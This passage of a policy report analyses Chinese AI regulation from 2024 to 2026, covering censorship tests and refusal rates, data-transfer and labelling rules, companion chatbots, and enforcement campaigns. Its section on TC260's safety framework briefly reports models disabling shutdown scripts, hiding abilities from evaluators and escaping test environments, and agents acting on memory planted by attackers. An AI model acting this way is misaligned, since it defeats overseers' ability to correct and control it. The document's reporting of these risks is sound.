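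The Chinese models refused between 30 and 60 percent of the questions and the Western ones at most 3 percent, according to a summary in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. To check whether these models were just weaker, Pan and Xu also asked 30 less sensitive questions, and the gap narrowed. This points to censorship, because a weak model would struggle with both sets.

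It is less clear that the CAC's test caused the difference. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect and eight months before TC260 published its numbers. They compared Chinese models with foreign ones, not the same models before and after filing. Older laws already required Chinese developers to keep banned content off their services, so they would probably have trained their models to avoid these subjects even without the test.

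Training data may explain part of the difference in tone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, an article for *Fortune*, that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Their American developers were not trying to pass a Chinese test, so the friendlier answers more likely came from the Chinese text in the training data, much of which had been through censorship. Training data can hardly explain the refusals, though, since GPT-4o was among the models that almost never refused.

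The refusal rates also do not show how a model would score on the TC260 test. A rate of 30 to 60 percent is far below the required 95 percent, but companies write their own question banks, and some of Pan and Xu's questions might be ones a model should answer. The short and inaccurate answers may matter more, because a developer that must limit refusals has a reason to let the model give a vague or official-sounding reply, which counts as an answer but tells the user little.

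### What control costs the industry

The checks themselves are affordable for a well-funded company. For a text-only chatbot, people must read at least 5,600 items: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At a minute each, that is about 93 hours of work. Hangzhou offers companies up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a filed model, depending on what they spent on evaluation and related work. This gives a rough idea of the costs officials had in mind, although the city also wants to attract AI companies and may be paying more than the test costs.

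Other costs are larger and harder to measure. The company has to filter all its training data, employ people to monitor the service, update its question banks every month and repeat the assessment after each important change to the model. It may also lose weeks or months waiting for approval. Fixed costs like these are a bigger burden for a start-up than for Baidu, unless the start-up can use the registration route.

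Chinese models caught up with American ones after 2023, which suggests that content control did not seriously hold back the technology. Singer and Sheehan judge that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, performed about as well as the most advanced American models, and DeepSeek had to satisfy the same regulator as other Chinese developers.

Its success shows that a country can censor its chatbots and still build excellent ones, which rules out the strongest version of the complaint. One reason may be that the test hardly affects the abilities developers compete on. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 protests can still write software or prove a theorem. The exemption for research may also help.

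Nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built without content control, so DeepSeek's success does not show that control did no harm. The harm is more likely to appear in consumer products that were delayed or never released, and in investment that went elsewhere. Singer and Sheehan report that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025. They name regulatory scrutiny as one cause, along with slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty, but do not estimate how much each contributed. They also suggest that a shortage of advanced chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next model, a problem that lighter content rules would not have solved.

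Singer and Sheehan also suggest why the CAC might tolerate some mistakes. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, whereas a post on social media can reach millions. If a model makes a forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen, one user reads it, and the Party keeps its control of public debate. The argument fits a test that accepts up to 15 wrong answers to 300 forbidden questions.

A chatbot's forbidden answer can reach many people, because users can post screenshots and a fault in a popular model can give many users the same answer. China had 602 million generative AI users by December 2025, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). Still, people who read such an answer alone do not know that others have read it too, so it is harder for them to act together than if they had all seen the same post.

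## What was eased and what was tightened from 2024 to 2026

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. They say the leadership loosens the rules to let companies grow when it thinks the country is behind in technology and the economy is weak, and tightens them when it feels strong.

In their account, light regulation and heavy investment lasted from 2017 to early 2020. A crackdown followed, while Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and the state felt able to fine Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. ChatGPT and the economic slump of 2022 ended the crackdown and led to the loosening of 2023.

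Singer and Sheehan found it hard to predict whether the rules would next tighten or loosen. DeepSeek's R1 model had restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology, which should lead to tighter rules, but the economy was still weak, which should lead to looser ones. They saw some early signs of tightening. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened its investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports.

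The theory is based on very few changes in policy, and it fits the first period poorly. The economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year then, yet the rules were light. Singer and Sheehan explain this by saying that leaders still thought China was catching up in technology. If they are right, leaders' confidence in China's technology matters more than growth, and one would expect the rules to have become stricter after DeepSeek's success.

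### Easier data transfers and a postponed law

The clearest easing came from the Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, which were not about AI. The CAC issued them on 22 March 2024 with the stated goal of lawful and orderly data transfers abroad. Until then, a company needed a CAC security assessment once it had sent abroad personal data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. For smaller transfers, it had to sign and file a standard contract.

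Under the 2024 rules, most companies that send ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year don't need a security assessment, a contract or a certificate. For data on 100,000 to 1 million people, they need a contract or a certificate instead of an assessment. The CAC had first proposed to exempt only transfers covering fewer than 10,000 people. It still requires an assessment for "important" data, for operators of critical infrastructure, and for sensitive data, such as health records, on 10,000 people or more.

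Reducing official review of data leaving the country saved companies time and paperwork. Any harm falls on the people whose data are sent abroad. The timing fits the theory of cycles well, because foreign investment had turned negative in 2023, as Singer and Sheehan report.

The postponement of a general AI law is less clearly a case of easing. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. This spared companies new general duties, but Chinese authorities have still drawn up about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Companies also still depend on interim measures that the CAC can rewrite without a vote in the legislature.

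The law is back on the agenda. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the NDRC, the planning ministry, said the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation") notes that the country still has no national AI law, and gives no date for a draft. The headline of Beijing Daily's report on the same press conference (2026) includes a promise to "clarify compliance boundaries", which many companies would welcome. The NDRC made the announcement at an event on new sources of growth, so the government was presenting the law at least partly as economic policy.

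### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. The CAC issued them in March 2025 with the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator. The rules' stated goals are the healthy development of AI and the protection of the public's rights and interests. A service that generates text, pictures, sound or video must add a visible label showing that AI made the item, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with the service's identity and a reference number.

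Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find one, mark the post as AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user says that AI made the file, the platform marks the post as possibly AI-generated. If the user says nothing but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI content. Most of the burden therefore falls on large platforms, which have to check material made with other companies' models as well as their own. These duties do not apply to a factory that uses a model internally.

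Hidden labels also help the authorities trace a file to the service that made it, whether the file is a fraudster's cloned voice or a banned joke about a leader. Singer and Sheehan group the rules with China's planned digital IDs as steps towards central control over AI output and data.

The timing does not fit their explanation. The CAC published the draft labelling rules in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, when by their account the leadership was still loosening controls. The deep synthesis rules had already required some labels since January 2023. DeepSeek's success did not prompt the draft, though it may have made officials more willing to enforce the labelling rules.

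### Human-like companions

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. The final version came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The CAC says it wants such services to develop soundly, and Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence and threats to information security among the risks.

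The draft required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, to watch for signs of dependence and to have a person take over if a user talked of suicide. Services with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users needed a security assessment. The draft also repeated the usual political limits on content. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists material that endangers national security first among the banned content.

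Geopolitechs' newsletter article *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft caused "heated discussion" among Chinese AI developers. The final text seems to have a narrower scope. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) interpreted the draft as covering personalised assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions. The final rules apply to services that offer *sustained* emotional interaction, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026), so a general assistant that consoles a user once would probably not be covered. Both versions cover only services for the public in mainland China, not companies' in-house tools.

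Four other bodies signed the final text, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists the NDRC directly after the CAC, as in 2023. The revision kept the duty to look after users. Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users and respond to them promptly, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Quality of service requirement in interim measures*. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services may not give minors content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits.

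These duties may cost a company more than the political test does. A chatbot can refuse to discuss Tiananmen without losing many customers, but a companion app makes its money from the user attachment that the rules require it to limit.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. They set out risks and recommend ways to reduce them, but none is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. A company that ignores it may therefore have more trouble with officials.

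The framework covered loss of control from its first version, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. Both versions described loss of control mainly as a future possibility.

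TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of human control over AI as partly a present problem. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It has a separate category for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and an appendix on managing their risks. These risks include an agent misusing its permissions or acting on false information that an attacker has planted in its memory. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

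Version 3.0 thus uses "security" in a sense much closer to the one common in international debates about AI safety, although it still lists illegal output as a risk. Its list of security risks also includes a grievance of Chinese industry, that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. It calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual penalties.

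The procedures that companies must complete have shifted much less. The content test before release still does not cover deception or escape from human control. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on agents. According to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour under these guidelines, and users should have the final decision. This is a step from principles towards practice, but a developer can measure its refusal rate far more easily than this kind of improvement.

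### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC's main campaign against AI misuse ran in two phases, alongside narrower actions.

| Action in 2026 | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, sites and apps penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlabelled AI content, announced in February | 543,000 | 13,421 | – |
| Short-video labels, January to mid-May | 520,000 | 68,000 | – |
| AI misuse, first phase, April to early July | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
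| AI misuse, second phase, to 2 September | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |
| Impersonation of public figures, announced in November | 47,000 | 3,961 | – |

The February figures come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), the short-video figures from Yicai Global (2026), the first-phase figures from Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026), the second-phase figures from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), and the November figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026). Most of these figures are minimums, and the actions may overlap, so adding the rows would not give a total for the year.

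The first phase dealt mainly with companies' own duties, such as filing their models, filtering output and adding labels. The second phase turned to what people made with AI, which probably explains why the number of penalised accounts rose while the number of products fell. In *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, an article for the state portal China.org.cn, Wang (2026) reports that nine open-source datasets were also removed in the first phase.

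In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase of a similar campaign had dealt with 3,500 products, 960,000 items and 3,700 accounts. The 2026 figures are four to seven times as high. Greater use of AI explains some of the rise, since China had over 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, but the number of users grew far more slowly than the number of penalties. The amount of AI-generated material may have grown faster than the number of users, so officials did not necessarily become stricter by the same factor.

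Enforcement also reached large companies. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CAC penalised three ByteDance products over missing labels: the video editor CapCut, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Dreamina. The campaigns also push work onto companies that did not make the offending material. Platforms have expanded their databases of faces and voices to catch impersonators, and app stores have rechecked apps they had already approved.

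Few of the published cases are openly political. The CAC's statement on the second phase, published by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes fake disaster footage, celebrity impersonations, disturbing cartoons for children and AI parodies of classic novels. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports an exception in June, when the CAC penalised accounts for false military stories that it said had damaged the army's image.

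These examples are weak evidence of what the CAC removed most often, because it chose them as public warnings and has little reason to publicize political posts it wants people to forget. The totals do not separate political speech from fraud or pornography.

### Which explanation fits

The growth in enforcement is the best evidence for a return to control, and two new sets of content rules in thirteen months are further evidence. But the CAC also approved more models than ever in these years. The 2026 notices report no penalty comparable to the Alibaba fine, and according to the second-phase statement, penalties for AI products, from warnings to closure, apply to those that refuse to correct their faults.

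China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links to a report of 4.5 percent economic growth in the third quarter, driven by technology exports. The exports could be used to explain tightening, but growth was also well below the 2017 rate, which could be used to explain loosening. This makes it hard to test the theory that the economy determines how strict the rules are.

The strongest evidence of continued support for AI development is the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which promotes AI across the economy, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) ("Blue book on AI safety governance"). The education, commerce and health ministries have since written guidelines for using AI in their fields. But most of this support comes from other parts of the state, so it is weaker evidence of the CAC's own approach. The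 CAC's easing of data transfer rules is better evidence of that, but it dates from 2024 and was not specific to AI.

A division between public content and industrial use explains more of the record than the theory of cycles does. The labelling and companion rules both cover services for the public, and the campaigns target material that people can see or buy online. Meanwhile, the state urges factories, hospitals and offices to adopt AI. Tightening and support could therefore grow in the same year, which the theory of cycles cannot easily explain.

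Some measures cross that line. The removal of open-source datasets affects developers before they have a product, and the reported limits on DeepSeek's staff are unrelated to its chatbot's output. In March 2026 several regulators issued rules on ethical review, which require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, according to Latham & Watkins. Some companies, such as ByteDance, fall on both sides of the line because they serve the public and sell AI tools to businesses.

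Even so, the division is the best fit of the three, and it predates DeepSeek's success. Article 2 of the Interim Measures already exempted services that the public could not use. Agents will make that exemption harder to defend, because an agent used inside a power company could cause a blackout without ever interacting with the public.
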